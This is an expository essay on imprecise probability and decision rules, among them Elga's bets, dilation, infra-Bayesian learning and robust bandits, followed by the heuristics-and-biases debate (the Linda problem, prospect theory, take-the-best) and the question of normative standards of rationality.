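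Maximality and worst-case maximisation also differ for the designer who had to choose between a quick rule and a slow one. On the original machine, the slow rule earns 5.7 on every problem, while the quick rule earns 6.3 on ordinary problems and 3.6 on hard ones. Suppose the designer knows only that between 10% and 40% of the problems will be hard. The quick rule then earns between 5.22 and 6.03 on average. Maximality allows either rule, while worst-case maximisation selects the slow one.

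### Elga's pair of bets

Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs is acceptable. In his example, an agent who cares only about money knows that she will be offered two bets on a proposition *H* in succession. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent will never refuse both.

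Suppose her credence in *H* runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she considers each bet separately, maximality allows her to refuse both, and worst-case maximisation requires her to, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5.

A stricter rule would prevent this. For example, she could bet as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. But then her maximum price for a ticket worth $100 if *H* is true would be exactly $45, and Elga thinks this removes the point of having an imprecise credence. It is hard to see how the evidence could justify a precise price if it doesn't justify a precise credence.

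Elga later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He accepted that an agent who maximises her worst case and plans ahead will take both bets. She can foresee that if she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because that changes a possible loss of $10 into a sure gain of $5. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B and end with nothing, so she accepts bet A.

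Maximality can also avoid the loss if the agent applies it to whole plans. Accepting both bets is $5 better than refusing both under every distribution, so maximality rules out the plan to refuse both. But she also has to follow her plan, and once she has refused bet A, maximality alone permits her to refuse bet B. She needs a further rule, like Thornley's against money pumps, that makes her choices depend on what she has already turned down.

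Other philosophers question whether refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, say that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also note that if his argument worked, a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, a conclusion that seems too strong. This argument is persuasive to people who already accept preference gaps. Elga offers no further argument against someone who would refuse both bets, and only asks readers to imagine such a person vividly.

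### Dilation

The philosopher Roger White found a case in which new information makes a precise credence imprecise. A friend picks a claim *X* about which you know nothing. He labels the heads side of a fair coin with whichever of "*X*" and "not *X*" is true, and the tails side with the other. He paints over the original markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "*X*" facing up.

Your credence in heads was ½ before the toss, and the coin has now landed with "*X*" facing up. If *X* is true, "*X*" is on the heads side and the coin has landed heads, and if *X* is false, it has landed tails. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in *X*, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not *X*" had landed facing up. Philosophers call this dilation. White regards it as a serious defect, since you know in advance that you will lose your precise credence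 whichever side you see.

One reply is that the result of the toss is relevant. After seeing "*X*", someone with credence 0.9 in *X* should become 90% confident of heads, and someone with credence 0.1 should become 10% confident. Only someone whose credence in *X* is exactly ½ should stay at ½ for heads. You have no settled opinion about *X*, so you can't tell what the evidence supports. Another reply is that the two possible states of belief after the toss differ, even though both have the range from 0 to 1 for heads. In one, every distribution gives probability 1 to "*X*" facing up, and in the other, every distribution gives it probability 0.

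These replies make dilation less mysterious, but it still affects decisions. Suppose you can pay €40 for a ticket worth €100 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the ticket's expected value is €50, for an expected profit of €10. After you look, its worst-case value is zero, so if you maximise worst-case value, you will refuse it whichever side you see. If you know this in advance, you will pay up to €10 to decide without looking. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as a drawback of worst-case maximisation. It conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, roughly that free information never harms an agent with precise credences.

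### Paralysis, pessimism and slow learning

Maximality often excludes very little. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, the expected value of a ticket that pays €1 on heads can be anything from €0 to €1. The same is true of a ticket on tails, so you can't rank the two, and maximality permits either. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks that such incomparability leads to paralysis. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that they wanted a theory in which some options can't be compared. DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the permitted options for other reasons, such as a duty to address present wrongs. He grants that when beliefs about the distant future are very imprecise, maximality lets someone who cares only about total consequences act in a very wide variety of ways. He thinks the fault may lie in that ambitious moral aim rather than in maximality.

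Worst-case maximisation always gives an answer, but the answer can be very pessimistic. A player who followed it would take a sure €1 over the €100 ticket on black, because the urn may contain no black balls. If she learned that it contained at least ten, the ticket's worst-case expected value would be €11.11 and she would take the ticket. The rule gives sensible choices only if it is applied to a sensible set of probabilities. If the set includes far-fetched possibilities, they will determine the choice.

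A very wide credal set can also prevent learning. If a person's credence that a coin always lands heads runs from 0 to 1, it will still do so after 100 heads in a row. Each distribution with a starting credence strictly between 0 and 1 moves towards 1, but some start so close to 0 that they barely move, so the range stays full. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance and recommended slightly narrower sets.

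Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, measured how using such sets affects a player's winnings in a simulated betting game. Each player saw four tosses of a coin and could then bet on the next one at a random price. The simulation repeated this 1,000 times with the same coin. One player was a standard Bayesian with a flat prior. Another had a credal set that ranged from a strong prior for heads to an equally strong prior for tails. This imprecise player gave each option's best expected result a weight of ¾ and its worst a weight of ¼, a rule that had outperformed other rules for imprecise beliefs in earlier tests.

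Suppose eight of the first nine tosses are heads and a ticket worth 1 if the next toss is heads costs 0.70. The standard player's credence in heads is about 0.82, so it buys the ticket. The imprecise player's credences run from 0.08 to 0.98, and under its decision rule it bets on tails. A worst-case maximiser would not bet. Over the whole game, the imprecise player did as well as the standard one when the coin's bias was moderate and worse when it was extreme. In earlier tests by the same group, no player with imprecise credences did better overall than the standard one.

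Part of this result comes from the choice of credal set. Each of its extreme priors has the weight of about 100 earlier tosses, compared with two for the flat prior, so the imprecise player was bound to learn slowly. Peden and colleagues accept that a narrower set would do better, but say it would represent the player's initial ignorance less well. DiGiovanni objects to such comparisons in general, arguing that average success on test problems is evidence for a way of forming beliefs only if the test problems resemble the real ones, and that judging whether they do requires beliefs about the real ones.

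### Learners that share a world

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Without it, a learner can become certain of something false. Suppose a learner is sure that a slot machine pays €1 either 30% or 90% of the time, but the true rate is 65%. If the learner begins with even odds and sees 650 wins in 1,000 plays, its odds in favour of 90% will be about 200 trillion to one. It will then turn down a sure 80 cents to play a machine that pays 65 cents on average. Further plays will only make it more confident.

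A learner could avoid this mistake by considering more rates, but considering more possibilities doesn't solve the problem if its environment contains another learner like itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who repeatedly play a known game. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes that it belongs to some class *H*. A strategy that does well against everything in *H* may have to be more complicated than anything in *H*. For instance, if *H* contains every strategy that takes at most a second per move, predicting all of them may take much longer than a second. Alice's own strategy would then lie outside *H*, and Bob's assumption about her would be false.

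The grain-of-truth problem is to find a natural, general class that contains its own best learners. Researchers have made progress using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, but Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as still open. The ideal agent AIXI has the same problem because it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable.

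A common alternative is to make no assumption about the environment and require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. This works for short lists. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees the chosen arm's payoff, the guarantee weakens as the list grows, and for infinite lists it is often impossible.

Another solution is to use imprecise hypotheses, since a learner that can't describe Bob completely may still know something about him. This kind of imprecision is more closely tied to computational limits than Levi's or Joyce's, because an outside observer with enough computing power could predict both players. DiGiovanni explicitly distinguishes his own view from this kind of imprecision.

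### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning with such hypotheses. For example, an agent might choose between two arms in each round. Arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.5. The agent knows only that arm 2's average reward lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and may change from round to round, perhaps in response to what the agent does. A Bayesian who treated every value in that range as equally likely would expect 0.65 and choose arm 2. An infra-Bayesian agent maximises its expected reward in the worst case, so it chooses arm 1. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected total is 500, while the expected total from arm 2 could be anywhere from 400 to 900.

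The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. Suppose it gives a 50% chance each to two hypotheses: that arm 2's average reward is always 0.8, and that the average is between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent averages over the two hypotheses and takes the worst case only within the second. Arm 2 is then worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent chooses it.

The theory's main addition to credal sets is its rule for learning. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it with objects called a-measures. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution *μ* over histories, a scale *λ* and an offset *b*, and it gives a payoff function *f* the value

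$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

The agent holds a set of a-measures and judges each plan by its lowest value across the set. When it makes an observation, it keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation. It removes the rest and adds to *b* whatever its plan would have earned there.

White's coin example shows what this achieves. Let *x* be the probability of claim *X*, and suppose the agent planned to buy the €40 ticket whichever side landed up. It now sees "*X*". The values below are in euros and are weighted by the probability of each branch.

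| Action after seeing "*X*" | From the branch it saw | From the other branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 50*x* − 20 | 30 − 50*x* | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 30 − 50*x* | between −20 and 30 |

Buying is worth €10 whatever *x* is, while refusing could be worth −€20, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to pay to avoid looking. An agent that forgot the other branch would count only 50*x* − 20, which could be −20, and would refuse. The obvious objection is that it is odd for a decision now to depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. An infra-Bayesian can reply that the plan was good and that the agent keeps to it by taking the other branch into account.

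### Robust bandits

Kosoy and Pathak study a version of the two-arm problem in which the agent must also learn which imprecise hypothesis is true. In what they call a robust bandit, each hypothesis *h* gives every arm *x* a credal set *h*(*x*) of possible outcome distributions. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for arm *x* and outcome *y*, the value of an arm under *h* is the lower expectation of its reward, and *V<sub>h</sub>* is the value of the best arm:

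$$v_h(x) = \underline{E}_{h(x)}[\,r(x,\cdot)\,], \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x)$$

Regret over *T* rounds is *T* times the best value under the true hypothesis, minus the learner's expected total reward. If the learner's rewards are *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

In the two-arm example, arm 1 has value 0.5 and arm 2 has value 0.4, so *V*\* is 0.5. A learner that always plays arm 1 has no regret, even if arm 2 would have given a reward of 0.9 every time. This standard is lenient because it compares the learner only with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

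Suppose there is also a rival hypothesis, under which arm 2 pays between 0.6 and 0.9. The learner can start optimistically, playing arm 2 while its average payoff stays close to 0.6 or above, and switch permanently to arm 1 if the average falls clearly below 0.6. If the rival hypothesis is true, the learner earns at least about the 0.6 per round guaranteed under that hypothesis. If the original hypothesis is true, the learner earns about 0.6 or more per round until it switches and 0.5 afterwards, which is at least the benchmark. In either case, its regret comes only from chance variation, and it may never find out which hypothesis is true.

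Kosoy and Pathak proved that a learner can do something similar efficiently in a much larger linear problem. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, given the arm. The set of solutions must also not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball. The learner keeps a region of combinations of arms and outcomes it considers possible and plays the arm with the best worst-case score. When the average outcome is too far from the region, the learner enlarges it, which it needs to do only about log *T* times.

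This learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, or a thousandth of a unit per round, ignoring constants. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known. Kosoy had shown earlier that √*T* could be achieved for a larger class of robust bandits, but without guaranteeing that the learner would run in polynomial time. She and Pathak first proved a bound of *T*<sup>2/3</sup> for the efficient learner, or 10,000 over a million rounds. They report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, then improved the bound to √*T*.

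The problem becomes NP-hard under small generalisations, namely if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general flat-sided shape, or if the equations involve products of three quantities instead of two. The first case is common, since the probability distributions over any list of categories form a simplex. In all three cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would have no fast method for finding the best arm, unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known but learning is still hard. A bounded agent therefore does not avoid hard calculations by replacing a precise hypothesis with an imprecise one, and doing so can add new ones.

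### Infra-Bayesian agents in simulation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It handles only small problems in which its actions don't change the state of the world. As a check, they gave it precise hypotheses in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

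Aryal and colleagues then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change unpredictably, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always played arm 2, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, when arm 1's chance was 0.7 and arm 2's was 0.4, it averaged 0.3 less per round than it would have with arm 1. A Bayesian agent that had settled on arm 1 could fall short by 0.5. But the Bayesian agents tested were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues note that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing from experience here and would have stayed with arm 2 however well arm 1 paid.

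Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed whether the agent will take only a closed box or also take a visible one. The visible box held $1, and the closed box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. With a predictor of accuracy *α*, taking one box earns 10*α* on average and taking both earns 10(1 − *α*) + 1, so one box is better when *α* is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. Because it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the test shows that it can evaluate policies in an environment that depends on them, but doesn't show that it can discover such an environment.

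In the last experiment, the agents did have something to learn, because they didn't know which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, which was either right or badly wrong. The table shows results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated highest, with regret measured against the best policy for the true world.

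| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior for risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding an arm that was almost always harmless, so its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent.

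The regrets in the table are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap had a 1% chance of going off on each pull. At those values, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and has an expected loss of 10 per pull from the trap in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid it whenever its credence in a risky world was above 4%. The disastrous results came from a prior of 1% in a setting where the true probability of a risky world was 99%, and a Bayesian agent that started at 50% would also have been cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent needed no prior for risk, but its designers still had to decide that a trap was possible and that it would be on the higher-reward arm.

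## Heuristics, biases and the authority of human data

Human judgment departs from formal standards in hundreds of patterns, including people's choices at Ellsberg's urn, and psychologists disagree about what these departures prove. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began working together around 1970, took the rules of probability and logic as the standard and measured how far people strayed from them. Since the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have instead asked which ways of deciding work well in which environments. They argue that a departure from the rules may not be a mistake. Both groups study heuristics, which are simple rules of thumb for making judgments and choices.

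### The Linda problem

The probability that two statements are both true cannot exceed the probability that one of them is true:

$$P(A \wedge B) \le P(B)$$

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that the rule also holds in theories that replace single probabilities with upper and lower ones, so a test of it doesn't depend on which formal theory is right. They grant that probability theory seldom gives one correct number for an event and only limits how a person's numbers may relate to each other.

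Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test describes Linda, a bright and outspoken single woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

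| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick a statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

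Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, a heuristic they call representativeness. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% put "feminist" first, then "feminist bank teller", then "bank teller". This ranking is sensible for resemblance, but resemblance doesn't obey the conjunction rule.

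Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answers break no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading by testing physicians, who ranked the likely symptoms of patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average over several problems, 91% of the answers ranked an unusual symptom (such as partial paralysis) as less likely than that symptom together with a common one (such as shortness of breath). When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

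Another test avoided the word "probability". A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times, and a player wins $25 if her chosen sequence turns up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because it turns up whenever the longer one does. But the longer one has a larger share of green, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

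### Rival readings of the question

The error rate also depends on how the experimenter puts the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it fell from 77% to 27% in a 1988 study that asked about frequencies, for example how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that most people don't read "probability" mathematically in the Linda problem but do think mathematically when asked "how many". Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed the effect of frequencies, and thought that counting makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that small payments for correct answers also reduced the error rate, and that letting people confer in twos or threes reduced it much further.

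Asking for frequencies rather than probabilities doesn't always prevent errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to call to mind. Each group saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

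In other experiments, the supposed right answer is open to dispute. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab in a night-time accident was Blue, and in tests he identified cabs correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the probability that the cab was Blue at 80%. The supposed right answer is 41%, because in 1,000 such accidents the witness would report "Blue" for 120 of the 150 Blue cabs and 170 of the 850 Green ones, and so would be right in 120 of 290 such reports.

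This calculation assumes that the two companies' cabs have accidents at the same rate. It also assumes that the witness has the same error rates on the street as in the test, where half the cabs were Blue. If he knows that most cabs are Green and says "Blue" only when he is especially sure, his report deserves more trust. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that the problem has no definite answer without a theory of how witnesses behave.

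Similarly, people who think that three heads followed by a tail is likelier than four heads are wrong about four tosses, where each sequence has a chance of 1 in 16. But Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren noticed that these people are right about which sequence is more likely to appear somewhere in a longer series of tosses. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, four contain heads-heads-heads-tails and only three contain four heads in a row. People encounter short runs of tosses within longer sequences, so they may have learned from experience to judge how likely a run is to appear in one.

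Rereadings of this kind explain some errors much better than others. They cast real doubt on the 41% answer but don't explain why a student would bet on the longer sequence of colours.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. Like expected utility theory, it multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. But it assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they own now, rather than valuing their total wealth. Losses count for more than equal gains, and each further euro matters less as a gain or loss grows. People also overweight probabilities below about one third and underweight those above it. They will pay more to remove the last bullet from a gun in Russian roulette than to reduce four bullets to three.

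Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If we ignore the other features of their theory, this makes an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 22.5 = −1.25, so people will refuse the bet. A later meta-analysis found a median of 1.69, which makes the same bet worth 1.55, so people will take it.

The reference point can depend on wording. Participants in one study chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

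The 1979 version of prospect theory also implied that people might prefer one gamble to another that only shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. The 1992 version removed this implication, so the theory still assumes that people respect dominance, even though it describes them as breaking the axioms of expected utility.

### Take-the-best

A hospital could sort heart-attack patients with at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 in the first 24 hours is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if his heart is beating unusually fast. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report that these questions classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. They call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree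 that it is adapted to the structure of its environment.

Their group has studied take-the-best more than any other heuristic. It predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure by consulting one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stopping at the first cue that distinguishes them. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate it with homelessness in American cities. In the table, 1 marks the cue value that usually goes with more homelessness.

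| Cue, most reliable first | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 0 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate below the median | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above the median | 0 | 1 |

Someone who has heard of only one of the cities might choose it, if familiar cities tend to score higher. Someone who knows both cities first checks whether they have rent control. Neither does, so she moves on to the vacancy rate, where Chicago has a 1 and New Orleans a 0. She stops there and predicts that Chicago has more homeless people per head. She never looks up temperature, which points to New Orleans. Her prediction is right, since Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New Orleans 2,671.

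The order of the cues comes from their validity. If a cue alone gives *R* right and *W* wrong predictions among the pairs it distinguishes, its validity is

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

Los Angeles and New York had rent control, with rates of 10,526 and 5,024. Among these four cities, rent control distinguishes four pairs and orders three correctly, for a validity of 0.75. Across all 50 cities in the data, its validity was 0.90. It gets Chicago and New York wrong. Take-the-best stops at rent control and chooses New York, so it cannot detect the error.

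### A contest with regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with three other methods in 1999. Multiple regression gives every cue a weight, chosen to minimise the squared error on known cases. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores differences in their reliability. Minimalist works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

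The tests used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school drop-out rates. Each data set had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. In each test, the methods learned from a random half of the objects (the training half) and made predictions about the other half. The table gives averages over the 20 data sets.

| Method | Cues used | Right on the training half | Right on the new half |
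|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but lost nine percentage points of accuracy on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. The result is surprising because regression had all the information take-the-best used and more.

Even the order of the cues can be overfitted to the data. In a test on the populations of German cities, nine cues could be ordered in 362,880 ways. The order that gave the most correct answers on half of the cities did worse on the other half than ordering the cues by validity, which ignores how they are related to each other.

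### Bias and variance

The standard explanation splits prediction error into the same parts that Hägele and colleagues measured in language models. Let the true outcome for a case *x* be *r*(*x*) plus random noise with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. A method learns from a random sample *D* and then predicts *h<sub>D</sub>*(*x*). If *h̄*(*x*) is its average prediction over all the samples it might have received, its expected squared error is

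$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h_D(x))^2\big] = \big(\bar h(x)-r(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(h_D(x)-\bar h(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the square of the bias, the second is the variance, and the third is noise that no method can remove. A method that always predicts 7 has no variance, but its bias is large unless the truth is near 7. A method flexible enough to match any sample has little bias, but it also fits the chance variation in each sample, so its predictions change from one sample to the next.

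For example, suppose that eating breakfast raises a pupil's test score by one point on average, and that scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 4. A researcher estimates the benefit by comparing ten pupils who eat breakfast with ten who don't. Her estimate is unbiased but has a variance of 16/10 + 16/10 = 3.2. Someone who assumes that the benefit is zero has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so his expected squared error is smaller, even though he ignores a real effect. The researcher's expected squared error is smaller than his only when she has more than 32 pupils in each group.

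In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this trade-off to argue that biased, specialised heuristics can work better for a mind than general-purpose methods. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and those weights vary a lot between small samples. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, and the few cues it usually consults tend to rank near the top in any sample.

The bias-variance explanation fits the contest only loosely, because the formula applies to squared error and the contest counted right and wrong answers. Under that scoring, variance matters only if it changes the answer. It will sometimes lead a method that leans towards the wrong city to choose the right one, when without variance the method would always be wrong. Error is then no longer the sum of a bias term and a variance term, because the effect of each depends on the other.

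### When one reason is enough

Gigerenzer and colleagues also proved that take-the-best makes the same choices as a linear model when the best cue weights are non-compensatory, meaning that later cues can never together outweigh an earlier one. For example, if the weights for three cues are ½, ¼ and ⅛, a city with only the first cue scores ½, while a city with only the other two scores ⅜. Four of the 20 data sets had non-compensatory weights.

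Take-the-best also tends to beat tallying when cues are scarce, meaning that their number is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of objects (at most five cues for 32 objects). Tallying improves when cues are plentiful, because many weak cues can correct errors from a few strong ones.

People seem to adjust to such differences. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had participants act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. Take-the-best determined about 90% of the correct answers for one group, while a weighted sum of all the cues determined about 90% for the other. As the participants received feedback, choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the first group and rarer in the second. This is evidence that people learn which kind of strategy works better, though their choices alone don't prove that they considered the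 cues one by one.

Critics also doubt that take-the-best requires as little computation as it appears to. Someone has to learn how valid each cue is and rank the cues accordingly before making the first prediction, and the count of 2.4 cues leaves this work out. Looking up fewer cues may also save no time if the brain processes cues in parallel rather than one after another.

### Better competitors

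Ordinary regression was a weak benchmark for small samples. Statisticians often use regularised models, which keep weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. In the breakfast example, the researcher could estimate the effect as a quarter of the difference between her two groups. Her squared bias would be 0.75<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.56, and her variance would be 3.2/16 = 0.2. Her total error would be about 0.76, compared with 3.2 if she used the full difference and 1 if she ignored breakfast. She would have to choose the fraction well, but she could test several on data she had set aside.

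Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine-learning methods, which the original contest had left out, did as well as take-the-best. In another comparison on the 20 data sets, a Bayesian network that accounted for the connections between cues was up to three percentage points more accurate on average, though it needed days of computing time.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian models whose prior assumptions about the cue weights are infinitely strong. With very weak assumptions, the models become ordinary regression. Models between the two extremes predicted best in all their simulations. So the heuristics probably do well because they contain roughly correct assumptions about the environment, and giving information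 less weight usually works better than ignoring it.

This weakens the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. The heuristics can still be useful, since a person without a computer may find take-the-best close enough to the best method and much easier to apply.

### Whether experiments can show irrationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He compared reasoning with grammar. A linguist works out the rules of English from what its speakers accept as correct, so she can find that speakers make slips, but not that they are all wrong about English. Cohen thought the standards of reasoning likewise come from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound. A psychologist's account of people's basic competence would come from the same intuitions, so it couldn't conflict with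 those standards. He concluded that apparent errors must be slips, illusions, gaps in education or mistakes by the experimenter.

The physicians' reactions give his argument some support. When experimenters showed a group of physicians their answers, most were surprised and dismayed, and did not defend what they had answered. They accepted the conjunction rule but had failed to apply it.

But people's intuitions don't always favour the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments about Linda, one based on the rule and the other on her resemblance to a feminist, and 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already objected in 1980 that many people might endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, even after reflection. Cohen could require more careful reflection and perhaps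 some training, but then the standard would no longer come from ordinary people, and experiments could show that ordinary people fall short of it.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that performance on many reasoning tasks correlated modestly across tasks and with measures of cognitive ability, which would not happen if errors were random slips. In one sample, students who avoided the conjunction fallacy had scored about 80 points higher on the SAT, an American college admissions test, than those who committed it. On some base-rate problems, however, students who gave the Bayesian answer had no such advantage.

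Stanovich and West took more able people's agreement with a standard as some evidence for it, and their lack of agreement as a reason to suspect that experimenters had applied the wrong standard. This is reasonable if ability helps people find right answers. But SAT scores, used as a measure of ability, also reflect schooling, so students with high scores may have just learned the experimenters' rules, and more able people could also share a mistake.

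### From "is" to "ought"

The difficulty goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans accused researchers on reasoning of doing the same. Researchers are most tempted to do this when several formal theories give different answers to one problem, because they may then choose the theory that fits what people do and call it the right standard.

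One reasoning problem uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. By the standard of logic, people should turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people turn over A alone, or A and 4. Oaksford and Chater argued that 4 can be more informative than 7 when someone is sampling a large world in which vowels and even numbers are rare. This may explain people's choices well. But a researcher who prefers it to logic as a standard only because it matches those choices is assuming that the choices are correct.

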